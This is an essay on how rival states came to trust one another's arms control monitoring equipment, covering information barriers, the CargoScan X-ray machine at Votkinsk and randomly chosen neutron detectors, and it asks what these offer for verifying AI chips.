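# How rival states came to trust each other's nuclear monitoring equipment, and what that offers for AI verification chips

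## Why two parties cannot easily trust one instrument

Verification is how each party to an arms control agreement checks that the others comply. Satellites do some of this work, but the rest requires people on site and often instruments, such as radiation detectors, cameras or devices for measuring the size of a missile. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states are diverting civil nuclear material to weapons, have relied on such instruments for decades. Arms control treaties adopted technical tools only at the end of the 1980s, as Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues recount in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026). In both settings, a government or agency has to trust a machine on another party's territory.

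Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, describe one such machine. The United States was then building a store at Mayak, in Russia, for up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled Russian warheads, and it wanted to confirm that the plutonium put there had come from weapons. In the design, a closed container stands beside a germanium detector, which measures gamma rays, and a set of neutron counters. A computer works out the ratio of two plutonium isotopes from the gamma rays, and can estimate the mass of the plutonium when the neutron counts are added. Russia classifies the isotopic composition of its plutonium, so the American inspectors may neither see these figures nor touch the machine. Instead, they see a light that is green if the item passed and red if it failed.

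An information barrier, made up of hardware, software and procedures, keeps a secret measurement inside the instrument and releases only an agreed result. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes one way to do this, in which the instrument compares the secret number with an agreed threshold and releases only whether the number is above it. Kouzes and Fuller's design also has a watchdog circuit that shuts the system down and erases all data if somebody opens it while a secret item is inside.

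The Russian side has to worry that the machine might reveal more than its indicator light shows. It might store the gamma-ray spectrum for someone to collect later, or leak it by radio or as a faint signal on a cable. Tolk (2007) warned in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* that even the timing can leak information, because a measurement that finishes quickly points to a stronger source.

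The American side has the opposite worry, that the light turns green whatever is in the container. In *Warhead Confirmation* (2014), a set of slides for visitors to Los Alamos National Laboratory, MacArthur pointed out that inspectors cannot see the object, the measuring system or the data, and asked why they should trust the lights.

Testing the machine beforehand does not settle this. Engineers in the field worry about a "hidden switch", a feature that makes an instrument perform correctly in tests and give altered results in real use. Kouzes and Fuller are blunt that functional testing can find a bad design, a manufacturing error or a broken part, and cannot find a feature that somebody triggers at a chosen moment. The information barrier makes matters worse, because the raw data that would let an inspector judge the result are exactly what the barrier removes. (It helps a little too.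 A good barrier blocks signals going in as well as out, so a host would find it harder to throw the switch from the next room.)

### Certification and authentication

Arms controllers call the inspecting party the monitor and the inspected party the host, because the equipment operates on the inspected party's territory. The monitor may be a state or an agency such as the IAEA. In a treaty between two nuclear powers, each country usually takes both roles in turn.

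Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* defines certification as the process by which the host gains confidence that the equipment is safe to use in its facilities and will reveal no sensitive information beyond what the agreement covers. Several of the host's offices have a say in certification, including those responsible for facility safety, physical security and secrecy. Authentication is the process by which the monitor gains confidence that the equipment reports accurately and that nobody has altered it to give a false impression of compliance.

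The two processes overlap a good deal. Brotz reduces both to one test, whether the equipment does what the parties agreed and nothing else. MacArthur and colleagues examine fourteen design principles, such as simplicity, modularity and complete documentation, and find that ten serve both parties. Only the host strictly needs a machine that releases nothing when it fails and holds no secrets when it is off. Only the monitor strictly needs features that reveal tampering and protection against unauthorised access, because the host already controls the building. Both parties also object to "black boxes", meaning any parts installed by the other side that they cannot fully inspect and understand.

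The IAEA uses these terms differently, which causes some confusion. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) describes authentication measures as assurance that information is genuine and really comes from a particular piece of equipment. It uses "vulnerability assessment" for a formal evaluation of the equipment's own security, by the agency or by outside experts. Two decades earlier, *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001), from an American government working group, had warned readers about the mismatch and then used "vulnerability assessment" mainly for something the host does to protect its own secrets.

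*The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) usefully distinguishes "authentication", the whole process of establishing that a system deserves trust, from "data authentication", the cryptographic part, in which the equipment attaches a digital signature or similar code to its data. Data authentication shows that a message came from a given instrument and that nobody changed it on the way, but it cannot show that the reading was accurate in the first place, since a detector with a hidden switch can sign false readings too. An old reading can also carry a genuine signature, so *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) includes proof that the equipment took the data in the right time window.

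Authentication also benefits an honest host. Tolk and colleagues point out that errors in unauthenticated data, or interference by a third party, can put a legitimate plant under suspicion of diverting nuclear material.

### The last private inspection

The two parties want very similar machines but find it hard to share one. The difficulty has more to do with who is alone with the finished instrument than with its design.

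Suppose the monitor builds the instrument, tests it and ships it to the host. The host will want to open it and inspect it in private, since a rival's machine may contain a transmitter or extra memory. But once the host's technicians have been alone with the machine, the monitor no longer knows what is in it and has to check it again. If the monitor takes it away to do so, the host will need to repeat its own inspection. Each private inspection undermines the previous one, and whoever inspects last could alter the instrument undetected. In the slides that accompanied their paper, MacArthur and colleagues reduce the problem to who gets the instrument last. Only one party can, and each would also prefer that the other had not built it.

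The parties can do some of the inspection together, but a joint inspection is usually short, and the most thorough checks involve taking components apart. An inspecting party also has a reason to keep its methods secret. Kouzes and colleagues treat the monitor's list of ways the host might cheat, and its judgement of how much checking is enough, as sensitive, because a host that does not know all the checks has more to fear from them. A host looking for bugs presumably has the same reason to keep its own methods secret.

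The monitor cannot wait until after the measurement to inspect the instrument either. *Defining the Questions* (Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) assumes that any component that has recorded classified information will stay in the host country, and that the monitor will not get to analyse it. The paper describes reverse engineering as a very reliable method, but the monitor can never use it on the instrument that produced the result it is relying on.

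Inspectors can partly solve this problem by using seals to check that nobody has touched the instrument since the last inspection. A seal is a device, such as a wire or a fibre-optic loop, that shows whether someone has opened the thing it closes. It does not keep a determined person out, and inspectors also have to examine the container, since someone may have got in another way. Seals help maintain a chain of custody, which is an unbroken record or physical assurance of who could reach an item, and when. If a camera also records the sealed box, a cheat has to defeat two different systems at the same time.

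These measures preserve the result of the last inspection, but they don't settle which side should make it. If the monitor seals the instrument after a private inspection, the host has to place a closed box, last opened by its rival, next to its plutonium. If the host inspects last, the monitor's seal only proves that the instrument hasn't been altered since the host finished. The monitor also only visits the facility, while the host is always there, and MacArthur and colleagues consider it extremely difficult for the monitor to maintain a chain of custody there at all.

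Kouzes and Fuller state that the host, never the monitor, has the last private access to the equipment before a classified measurement. Tolk adds that once the host has certified the equipment, only people the host trusts may be alone with it. The monitor then needs another reason to trust the equipment, so Los Alamos proposed letting it choose at random from several certified copies, one to use and one to take home.

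### Total confidence and "appropriate" confidence

This outcome reflects the parties' unequal demands. According to MacArthur and colleagues, the host requires total confidence in certification, while the monitor requires only "appropriate" confidence in authentication. The word "appropriate" comes from the official 2001 US definition.

The difference makes some sense, because a state cannot take back a warhead secret once it has leaked, while a monitor that doubts one reading can still compare it with declarations, satellite pictures and other inspections. Mayhew and colleagues stress that no single measure supports a verification system alone. The monitor could not get certainty anyway, since Kouzes and colleagues expect the cost of authentication to rise ever more steeply as the required confidence increases, without the confidence ever reaching 100 percent. The host presumably faces much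 the same engineering limits in seeking total confidence, though it has the advantage of its own walls and guards.

MacArthur and colleagues give two reasons why the inequality is smaller than it looks. First, most such agreements are reciprocal, so a host that makes inspections needlessly difficult knows that its own inspectors will soon be the visitors. Hauck and colleagues similarly describe every country as wanting to learn as much as it can about the others while revealing little about itself, so each one feels both sides of the conflict. Second, either party can veto the design, so an instrument that doesn't satisfy the monitor will not be used, even if the host is happy with it.

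The strength of both reasons depends on the setting. Reciprocity works between two nuclear powers with comparable arsenals, but not for the IAEA, which sends inspectors and never has to receive any. The veto is worth less to a monitor, which may lose the measurement it wanted if it rejects an instrument, than to a reluctant host, which loses little.

MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both governments are committed to the agreement, officially and unofficially. That is reasonable for showing how two teams of engineers could design something together, but it is less reassuring about whether either side could trust the result, because a monitor authenticates equipment largely in case the host's commitment is false. Tolk and colleagues report that the IAEA's vulnerability studies assume the adversary is the plant's operator, backed by the host state.

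The Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002 suggests that authentication may be the part more likely to remain unfinished. In it, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked out how to place surplus weapons material under international inspection. They developed a measuring system with an information barrier, which met the host's main concern. But according to Mayhew and colleagues, the effort lost political momentum while questions about authenticating the equipment were still open.

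### Who supplies the instrument

Much depends on where the instrument comes from, since that decides which party starts with knowledge and which has to catch up.

In most IAEA inspections, the agency, as the monitor, designs or procures the equipment and checks that it works, and the host then gets an opportunity to certify it. States can accept this in civil plants partly because the secrets there are mostly commercial.

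For warheads and their components, by contrast, the host is usually expected to supply and operate the instrument, while the inspectors watch and give instructions under an agreed procedure. This protects the host's secrets very well. The monitoring party authenticates the instrument afterwards, and MacArthur and colleagues say its opportunity to do so is often very constrained.

The parties can also develop the instrument together, so that both know the design and each keeps an identical reference copy. MacArthur and colleagues favour this approach, although they admitted in 2012 that nobody had yet fully tried it. Hauck and colleagues warn that it takes patience, time and money. Full documentation of a host-built instrument would bring some of the same benefits, but the monitor's engineers would have to work out afterwards what they could have learned by helping to build it. Brotz mentions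 a variant in which the host and monitor each supply some of the components and assemble the instrument together just before use.

Finally, a party can buy the equipment on the open market. Apart from price, the advantage is that a manufacturer cannot easily tamper with a customer's unit without knowing who the customer is. Tolk therefore recommends "blind buys", anonymous purchases of hardware and software wherever possible. He includes compilers, the programs that turn readable source code into machine code, because a doctored compiler could insert a hidden function into clean software. He would also buy enough microprocessors and memory chips at the start to last for the whole inspection regime, from a single production lot if practical. A blind buy protects against tampering aimed at one customer, but not against a defect or hidden function that the manufacturer put into every unit.

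Brotz counts equipment as supplied by whichever party last had sole control of it. If the host orders a commercial detector from a catalogue and has it ready when the inspectors arrive, the detector is host-provided rather than neutral, and the monitor should authenticate it accordingly. The brand is irrelevant because the host has had time alone with the device. The rule identifies who had the last chance to tamper, which is what matters for the conflict over access. Anything the manufacturer did before either party took delivery is a separate problem, though it may be a small one for a simple radiation detector.

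This problem is unlikely to be small for AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. If rival states agreed to limit their use of AI, they might want to check compliance through reports from the chips. A commercial vendor would have designed the chips, the host would keep them in its own data centres, and the monitor would have to trust their reports. Which of the practices that states and the IAEA developed for nuclear instruments could be used for such chips?

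## The American X-ray machine at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk

In March 1990, American inspectors began X-raying Soviet missiles as they left their factory at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. The United States supplied the X-ray machine, and its own people ran it. This was nearly the opposite of the design for Mayak, where inspectors could neither touch the instrument nor see its data.

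The inspections came from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the two countries signed in December 1987. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. Inspectors could watch old missiles being destroyed, but they had more difficulty confirming that no new ones were being built, because the Votkinsk plant, which had assembled the banned SS-20, was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted.

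The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were hard to tell apart from the outside. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official American history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, they had similar first stages, travelled in closed launch canisters of similar size and weight, and left the plant in similar railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages, the second 2.87 metres long, while the SS-25 had three, with a second stage of 3.07 metres. American officials worried that an SS-20 might leave the plant in an SS-25 canister. To rule that out, inspectors had to detect the 20-centimetre difference in second-stage length while the missile was in a closed canister inside a closed railcar.

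The treaty let each country keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could not enter the plant, but they could patrol its fence, measure whatever came out of the gate, and have a missile canister opened eight times a year. Those openings might deter cheating, but most missiles would still leave unseen, so the Americans wanted to X-ray every one with a machine called CargoScan. The official history records that Washington would not consider its monitoring fully operational until the machine was in use. The American side had particularly insisted on monitoring the factory gates, according to *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, from the National Academies Press, but it was Soviet negotiators who proposed the imaging devices.

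### Each side brought its own equipment

The Soviet Union also monitored a gate, at Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987. At both sites the inspecting country supplied its own instruments, so the Americans at Votkinsk had little reason to suspect that their X-ray machine was built to deceive them. Soviet officials, however, had to accept a powerful X-ray source and a roomful of American computers at the gate of one of their most secret factories. The host had the harder trust problem, and most of the rules are about certification.

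The equipment at Magna was much more modest. The Soviet monitoring building arrived by air in July 1988 as four prefabricated modules, along with two booths for the side exits. American officials inspected the shipment at the airport before letting it go to the site. For the first months the Soviet inspectors worked mostly by eye, with a tape measure and a fixed measuring rod, at a plant where 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. Later they had closed-circuit television, switches that showed whether a gate was open, and infrared and magnetic sensors that detected passing vehicles.

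The American hosts had a similar worry about bugs, on a smaller scale. According to the agreed description of the Soviet sensors, the infrared transmitters put out no more than 0.1 watts and the magnetic sensors transmitted nothing. At both sites, inspectors' patrol radios could contain no components that would let them work on more than one agreed frequency, and the host could examine the radios at any time.

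At Magna, which had no X-ray machine, the Americans opened large vehicles and let the Soviet inspectors look at and measure the missile stages inside. The Soviet Union could give notice that it wanted to switch to imaging, but it would then have had to explain which design features stopped its machine from imaging the parts of a missile that the two sides had excluded. The United States would have designed and put up the building around the machine. The two sides also agreed in advance that the Soviet machine's resolution would be no better than 10 millimetres, which guaranteed the host that the picture would be somewhat blurred.

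MacArthur and colleagues count on reciprocity to keep hosts reasonable, and it was quite visible at Votkinsk. Soviet officials frequently brought up how the Americans were treating the Soviet inspectors in Magna, Utah, and the two American officers who took turns commanding the Votkinsk site often flew there to find out for themselves. But only the Soviets had to let their rival X-ray their missiles, and Votkinsk was still assembling some of their most modern ones.

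### Bringing a rival's equipment into the country

The treaty's 1987 inspection protocol let the host examine any equipment that inspectors brought in, to make sure that it could not perform "functions unconnected with the inspection requirements of the Treaty". Brotz later proposed a similar test for both certification and authentication. The two governments agreed on a procedure for the host's examinations in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which they signed in Geneva on 21 December 1989.

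An annex to the Memorandum lists the equipment for each site, mostly by make and model. The American list for Votkinsk includes Zenith computers, an IBM printer, Cohu cameras, an RCA video recorder, AT&T fibre-optic cable, a Xerox fax machine and the floodlights. Much of this was ordinary commercial equipment, so a host that knew the model number would know roughly what should be inside and could in principle buy another one to compare. The inspecting side could replace a broken item with a different model only if the other side agreed, at the time of replacement, that it had a similar purpose and characteristics.

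The list was least specific about the equipment the Soviet hosts had most reason to fear, the computers that would handle X-ray images of their missiles. It describes even the lamp-holders in more detail. It names the maker of CargoScan's imaging system and the exact model of its X-ray source, but identifies the rest of the machine only by terms such as "control system", "data processing equipment" and "data display system", with no model numbers.

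The Memorandum then set out how a shipment should travel:

1. At least ten days before delivery, the inspecting side's embassy gave the host an inventory. It stated the weight and dimensions of each pallet, matched the contents of every container to an entry in the agreed list, and showed where at the gate each major item would go.
2. The host examined the cargo, either at the airport or at the site, as it preferred. Inspectors could be present throughout.
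3. If the examination took place at the airport, the inspectors repacked the equipment and both countries put their seals on it. The inspectors could watch every transfer from one vehicle to another and, if there was an unforeseen delay, could watch the cargo inside the vehicle.
4. At the site, both sides checked the seals together. The inspectors opened the containers in front of their escort.
5. The two sides compared the contents with the agreed list and signed a joint inventory. Only then could installation begin.

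The inspectors also had to give the host the installation drawings and manuals, and discuss them, before starting the work they described. They had to do the same with the operating and repair manuals before using them at the site. Host personnel could watch the equipment being installed, tested and operated.

Even after approval, the inspectors had to stop using a piece of equipment and take it out of the country if it turned out to have a function unconnected with the treaty, whether or not anyone had used that function. The wording leaves open who decides that such a function exists. This could have led to trouble with almost any computer, since a general-purpose machine can always do something else. The rule was clearer for items that inspectors carried in themselves. The inspectors could argue their case, but if the escort remained unconvinced, the item did not go to the site, and both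 team leaders wrote down their views for their governments.

These rules avoid the problem of the last private inspection, because Soviet officials could look at everything but American inspectors could always be in the room. The drawback was presumably a shallower examination. The rules for equipment at the gates did not explicitly allow the host to take anything apart, although the same document did allow this for the neutron detectors used at missile bases. A host that suspects a bug would also rather search for it without the equipment's owner watching.

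The Soviet side could accept this partly because it had other ways to protect its secrets. The equipment stood outside the plant's fence, so it could only record what the host brought to it. The two governments had also agreed in great detail on what CargoScan would be able to image.

### What CargoScan could see

CargoScan worked like an airport baggage scanner, but on a much larger scale. A linear accelerator, which produces X-rays by driving fast electrons into a target, sent a thin vertical fan of rays across a railway spur to an array of detectors. The beam was about a centimetre wide where it met the railcar. A cable pulled the railcar through the beam at 18 centimetres a second, and the machine built up a picture slice by slice. Each pixel corresponded to 7.2 millimetres, so the 20-centimetre difference between the two second stages covered about 28 pixels, more than enough to tell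 them apart.

The agreed image covered only a small part of the missile. It ran along the cylindrical part of the second stage, 307 centimetres, with a margin of 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other. Even there, the Americans could see only a strip along the top of the missile and another along the bottom. Everything within 69.5 centimetres of the missile's centre line was off limits, which left a blank band 139 centimetres high through the middle of the image.

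The strips had to show the four points where the curved ends of the stage's motor casing crossed the edges of the blank band. Inspectors could work out the stage's length from these points without seeing the propellant or anything else in the middle of the motor. The parties also agreed that the points could not fall at the extreme edges, where the quality might be poor, so that the host could not meet the requirement with an unusable image.

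A scan went as follows:

1. The host told the inspectors at least 30 minutes ahead that a railcar was coming and whether it held a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20.
2. The inspectors calibrated the X-ray machine in the host's presence.
3. The host stuck markers on the outside of the railcar to show where the beam could start and stop. It also supplied the figures for setting the height of the X-ray detectors. The inspectors made the adjustment while the host watched, and the host confirmed it.
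4. The host opened the railcar. The inspectors looked inside and measured the canister, and the host closed the railcar again.
5. The host hung small radiation detectors on the side of the railcar nearest the X-ray source, some inside the agreed area and some outside it.
6. The inspectors attached the railcar to the cable and pulled it through. They turned the beam on when the first marker came into view and off at the second.
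7. Both sides read the radiation detectors. They each signed two paper copies of the image, which went into the monthly inspection report.

The small radiation detectors showed the host whether the X-rays had strayed outside the agreed area. Both sides had to trust them, so the detectors normally stayed in a tamper-resistant container under joint control. Before each scan, an inspector and an escort confirmed that all the detectors read zero. They then picked two at random, exposed them to a known dose and checked the readings together. The negotiators had been unable to choose between two types of detector, so under the Memorandum the parties had three months after installation to test both, and could use both if they still disagreed.

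If a scan covered more of the missile than allowed, the inspectors had to erase the image from the machine's memory while the host watched, then repeat the scan. The host could also place shielding to keep the X-rays away from the forbidden parts of the missile. The inspectors had to tell the host before switching on the X-ray source, even for a test, and the host could use its own instruments to measure the strength of the X-rays and record when they went on and off.

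The inspectors saw real data, without an information barrier of the kind designed for Mayak. The host protected its secrets by restricting what could be measured. If shielding keeps X-rays away from part of a missile, no hidden program in an American computer can reveal that part. The host can check with a radiation detector that the shielding worked, so it does not need to understand the computer. The erasure rule is a weaker protection, because it only helps if the host knows every place where the machine might have kept a copy of the data.

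The Soviet side also worried about what the X-rays might do to the missile's solid fuel. The limits in the Memorandum allow a rough estimate of the dose. The accelerator could deliver at most 780 rads a minute at a distance of one metre (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The near wall of the railcar had to be at least three metres away, where the intensity falls to a ninth of that, or about 1.4 rads a second. At the railcar's agreed speed, each point on it crossed the beam in under a tenth of a second and received a little over a tenth of a rad, less than a hospital patient typically absorbs in a CT scan.

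The parties also had to decide what would happen when the machine broke down, since a monitor could otherwise hold up missile deliveries with a faulty scanner. If the inspectors found a fault during calibration and could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could leave without a scan. But if the host had caused the fault, or if the cause was *force majeure* (an event outside the parties' control), the railcar had to stay until the machine worked again. So the monitor bore the risk of ordinary breakdowns, and the host could not avoid a scan through sabotage that the inspectors could prove. The Memorandum provided no way to settle a dispute over who had caused a fault.

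### Why the Americans could believe the picture

The rules cover authentication in far less detail than certification. The Americans needed little help with it because they never gave up the machine. They had procured it themselves, could watch while the host examined it, and could follow it to the site. They installed it in their own compound in front of the plant, though Soviet engineers laid the foundation, built the rail spur and put up a shielding wall. The protocol barred the host from interfering with the installed equipment or restricting the inspectors' access to it.

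The inspectors could also calibrate CargoScan daily, which would have shown if the machine had drifted or somebody had clumsily damaged it. It was protected against a hidden switch because Soviet technicians had no opportunity to install one.

That protection depended on having people at the site. American inspectors staffed it around the clock from July 1988 and worked in pairs as a matter of policy. In August, the first employees of a contractor, the Hughes Technical Services Company, arrived to run and maintain the equipment, and within a month there were 23 of them, including electronic technicians and data specialists. Their constant presence avoided the difficulty that monitors have in maintaining a chain of custody at a facility they only visit.

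The Americans also had a check that did not depend on CargoScan. They could choose eight missiles a year and look into the open canister to see and measure the stages. If CargoScan had been showing SS-20s as SS-25s, each of these inspections might have exposed it. The treaty also allowed the Americans to add data authentication devices, but the Memorandum left the details for later agreement. Inspectors sat next to the machine and read its screen, so they had less need for cryptographic proof of where the image came from.

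This authentication was strong and required very little trust in the host or in any third party except the manufacturers. It was also expensive, because the United States kept up to 30 people at one factory gate, with dormitories, an office building, a warehouse and a sauna. In January 1989, the Air Force made ten cargo flights to supply the site. This arrangement is practical when a modest number of missiles passes through a single gate.

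### The dispute of March 1990

None of this could force the host to put a railcar through the machine. In June 1989, Soviet officials still had to approve CargoScan's technical documents, and later the equipment and operating procedures. The main modules were in place by mid-November. The accelerator followed in January 1990, after the Memorandum was signed, and American experts tested the system and declared it ready.

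Soviet officials disagreed, and in late February they raised several concerns, including the storage of data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. According to the official history, the American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered them point by point, citing the treaty and the Memorandum, but did not persuade them. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalled in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015), an article for The Moscow Times, that the Soviet side was wary of the X-rays' effect on the solid fuel and of the design details they might reveal.

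On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The inspectors took their usual measurements, and Peterson asked for a scan. The Soviet side refused to move the railcar to CargoScan because it had not yet agreed that the machine was ready. But both sides agreed to put the railcar in a nearby inspection building inside the American compound, where it stayed under constant watch while their governments talked.

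Two newspaper columnists reported that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on the American technicians. Lifflander denies this, saying the guards had rifles, never pointed them at anyone, and put them on the floor while the two sides threw a foam football around. The plant's managers worried about the Soviet Defence Ministry's fines for late deliveries. They told the Americans, half in jest, that the fines had reached $27,000 and that a contribution would be welcome.

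The standoff ended on the evening of 9 March, when the plant's officials announced that the railcar would leave at once and that others would follow without scans. Peterson declared that the Soviet side had denied the United States its rights under the treaty. He had photographs taken and asked the Soviet side to open the canister, which they did. Lifflander recalls shining a flashlight along the missile and seeing three stages, which suggested it was an SS-25. Two more railcars with missiles left later that day. The inspectors examined them by hand but not with CargoScan.

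Secretary of State James Baker protested formally to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. A small group of experts sent by the two governments then spent five days at Votkinsk reviewing the procedures and technical problems with the people who worked there. They agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan operate as the Memorandum intended. By the end of March the inspectors were scanning railcars.

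Both sides had a case. The Memorandum allowed the inspecting country to begin installing and using its equipment once both sides had signed the joint inventory, which supports Peterson. But it left some things to be settled after installation, including the choice of radiation detectors and the objective criteria for deciding whether a poor image meant a faulty machine. The Memorandum was only ten weeks old, and the three months for testing the detectors may not have run out. The objection to magnetic tape was also reasonable. A host that relies on watching inspectors erase an image will want to know about every tape that might still hold it, and the equipment list barely described CargoScan's data processing.

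The Americans weren't consistent about how serious the refusal was. Lifflander says they called it an "ambiguity" at the time rather than a violation. Three years later, a presidential report to Congress listed it among six Soviet violations of the INF Treaty, while noting that the United States had changed its procedures to satisfy the Soviet objections. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, concluded that none of the six was militarily significant and attributed them mostly to Soviet sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. That seems fair for CargoScan, since the inspectors had looked inside one of the three missiles that left on 9 March. A state trying to smuggle out an SS-20 is also unlikely to have chosen a day when its foreign ministry was about to receive a protest.

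Because the Americans had possession of CargoScan, they had good reason to believe any image it produced, but they needed the host's cooperation to obtain each one. When the host withheld it in this dispute, they used a tape measure and a flashlight instead and made a diplomatic protest.

### START dropped the X-rays

The next treaty, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, kept American inspectors at the Votkinsk gate but without the X-ray machine. The treaty did not allow radiographic imaging, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a 2007 fact sheet from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). American monitoring under START began in January 1995 at Votkinsk and at Pavlograd in Ukraine, where it lasted only until May.

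The monitors still measured vehicles, looked inside those large enough to hold a missile, and measured and inspected each canister. They also recorded the unique identifier on every SS-25 and every SS-27, a newer missile, that left the plant. The different task probably explains part of the change. START limited the number of long-range missiles, so its monitors mostly had to count and identify what came out, whereas the INF inspectors had to show that an SS-25 canister did not contain an SS-20. A host can also certify a serial number and a tape measure much more easily than an X-ray machine. The right to use CargoScan expired when INF portal monitoring ended at both Votkinsk and Magna on 31 May 2001.

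## Choosing among copies: neutron detectors and random selection

CargoScan covered only one factory gate, and the Soviet Union could have kept a banned SS-20 at a missile base in a canister declared to hold an SS-25. American inspectors made only short visits to the bases and could not bring an X-ray machine the size of a building, so they brought portable neutron detectors. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons that pass through the wall of a launch canister. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by how many neutrons came out, and where.

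The 1989 Memorandum (text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists) has separate rules for these detectors. Americans stayed with CargoScan at Votkinsk at all times, but the neutron detectors were stored on Soviet territory between inspections. The Soviet side also had to allow a rival's electronics within half a metre of its nuclear missiles.

### The host buys one to study

Before the first measurements, the Americans had to bring three detectors to the point of entry, the airport where inspection teams arrived. The Soviets chose one and bought it, so they could presumably take it apart in private. After 30 days, they had to tell the Americans whether inspectors could use such devices.

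The other two stayed at the point of entry for the Americans to use. The Soviet side could also examine these for up to five days, but only with the Americans present. It could partly dismantle them but had to use methods that did no damage. The Americans could then test the detectors again to make sure the examination hadn't impaired them.

Between inspections, the detectors stayed in containers with American locks and seals, inside a storeroom that neither side could open alone. An arriving team had up to four hours to check the containers and test the detectors. If a container was intact and its detector worked, the team used that detector. Otherwise, it used a new one it had brought, after the host had examined it. When a detector failed inside an undisturbed container, the Americans had to take it home, then tell the Soviet side why it had failed and how they would prevent a recurrence.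 This presumably made it harder to use a fake breakdown as a pretext for bringing in a different machine.

These rules largely avoid the conflict over the last private inspection. The host privately studied a detector that no inspector would use, and the monitor watched every examination of the detectors that inspectors would use.

It also mattered that the host chose which detector to buy. If the Americans had hidden a transmitter in one of the three, the Soviet side would have had a one-in-three chance of buying that one. Even if it bought a clean one, its technicians would have spent a month learning what the inside of a clean detector looked like before they opened the other two. If all three had contained transmitters, one would certainly have ended up in a Soviet laboratory, though the technicians would still have had to recognise it.

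The purchase had a drawback for the Americans, because a host that owns the inspectors' detector can practise fooling it. It could, for instance, work out how much shielding makes an SS-20 look like an SS-25. Seals and retests don't protect against this, so the Americans also needed ways to check the readings.

### Checking the readings

The two sides began by measuring missiles whose type they knew. The Soviet side presented nine canisters with SS-20s and nine with SS-25s, and the Americans chose two of each. While the Americans watched, the Soviet side measured each chosen canister at 57 points on a half-metre grid below it, and at other points along its top and one side. They took two readings at each point, and a third if the first two differed by more than 30 percent. The Americans then picked one canister of each type for the Soviet side to open, and looked inside to confirm that it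 held the right missile.

These benchmarks had to show that the two missiles differed clearly in the number of neutrons and their pattern. In later inspections, the team chose up to ten of the grid points and up to four points along the top. The inspectors accepted the missile as permitted if every reading was within 50 percent of the SS-25 benchmark; otherwise, the host had to open the canister.

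Three warheads should give off very roughly three times as many neutrons as one, so even a 50 percent tolerance should be tight enough to tell them apart. The wide margin also spared the host from opening canisters because of small differences between missiles. Since an odd reading led to an opening, a host that broke the detector or shielded a missile clumsily would only have given the inspectors a reason to look inside.

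After measuring all the canisters, the team also picked one for the host to open, regardless of the readings. Because this check did not depend on the detector, it could expose an SS-20 that the host had learned to disguise or a detector that somebody had altered. If one canister in ten held a disguised SS-20, opening one would have a one-in-ten chance of finding it, which is low for a single visit but increases over several.

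### START and New START

START kept the neutron detectors but used them for a simpler task, which was to confirm that an object was not nuclear when the host said it wasn't. The object could be a conventional cruise missile, or something on the front of a missile that might have been an extra warhead. Inspectors chose where on the object to measure, and the host's escort took two readings in front of them. The object passed if the average was no higher than a number calculated beforehand. If it was higher, the inspectors recorded this in their report.

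The equipment was also simple. The U.S. Department of State's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* lists what the treaty allowed. An American set had two neutron detectors with a counting time of 150 seconds, two electronic counters, and accessories such as batteries and pocket calculators. It also had a small radioactive source that gave off about 3,000 neutrons a second and that the inspecting side had calibrated beforehand. The Soviet set was similar. A host has little to fear from a machine that only counts neutrons, and both sides could read the count without an information barrier.

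Under START, the host no longer chose among three detectors. The inspecting side delivered one of each item for every detector model, except the calibration source, and the host could buy or examine them. The host again had 30 days to decide whether to allow the equipment. The inspecting side could retest its detectors after the host had examined them, under rules agreed in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where the parties settled practical questions. It then stored them in its own tamper-proof containers, with no more than three sets at each point of entry. An arriving team could choose any stored set or use one it had brought.

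The exception for the calibration source makes sense because the inspectors used it to check whether the host's examination had damaged a detector. With an identical source, the host could have practised altering a detector so that it still passed the test. But calibration only tests whether a detector works properly, so a detector with a hidden switch could still pass.

The New START treaty of 2010 used the same kind of measurement. Sandia National Laboratories had designed the American detectors in the late 1980s for the INF Treaty, and the same generation of equipment was approved for both START and New START. Sandia eventually built a lighter version because the old one was becoming hard to maintain. Such slow change suits this kind of verification, since START's rules required the host to examine every new model.

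New START allowed 18 inspections a year, which some critics thought too few. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011) quotes a reply from Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists. If Russia put too many warheads on 10 percent of its missiles and lied about it, one random inspection would miss the violation 90 percent of the time, two would miss it 81 percent of the time, and three 73 percent. After ten inspections, the chance of catching it would be about two in three.

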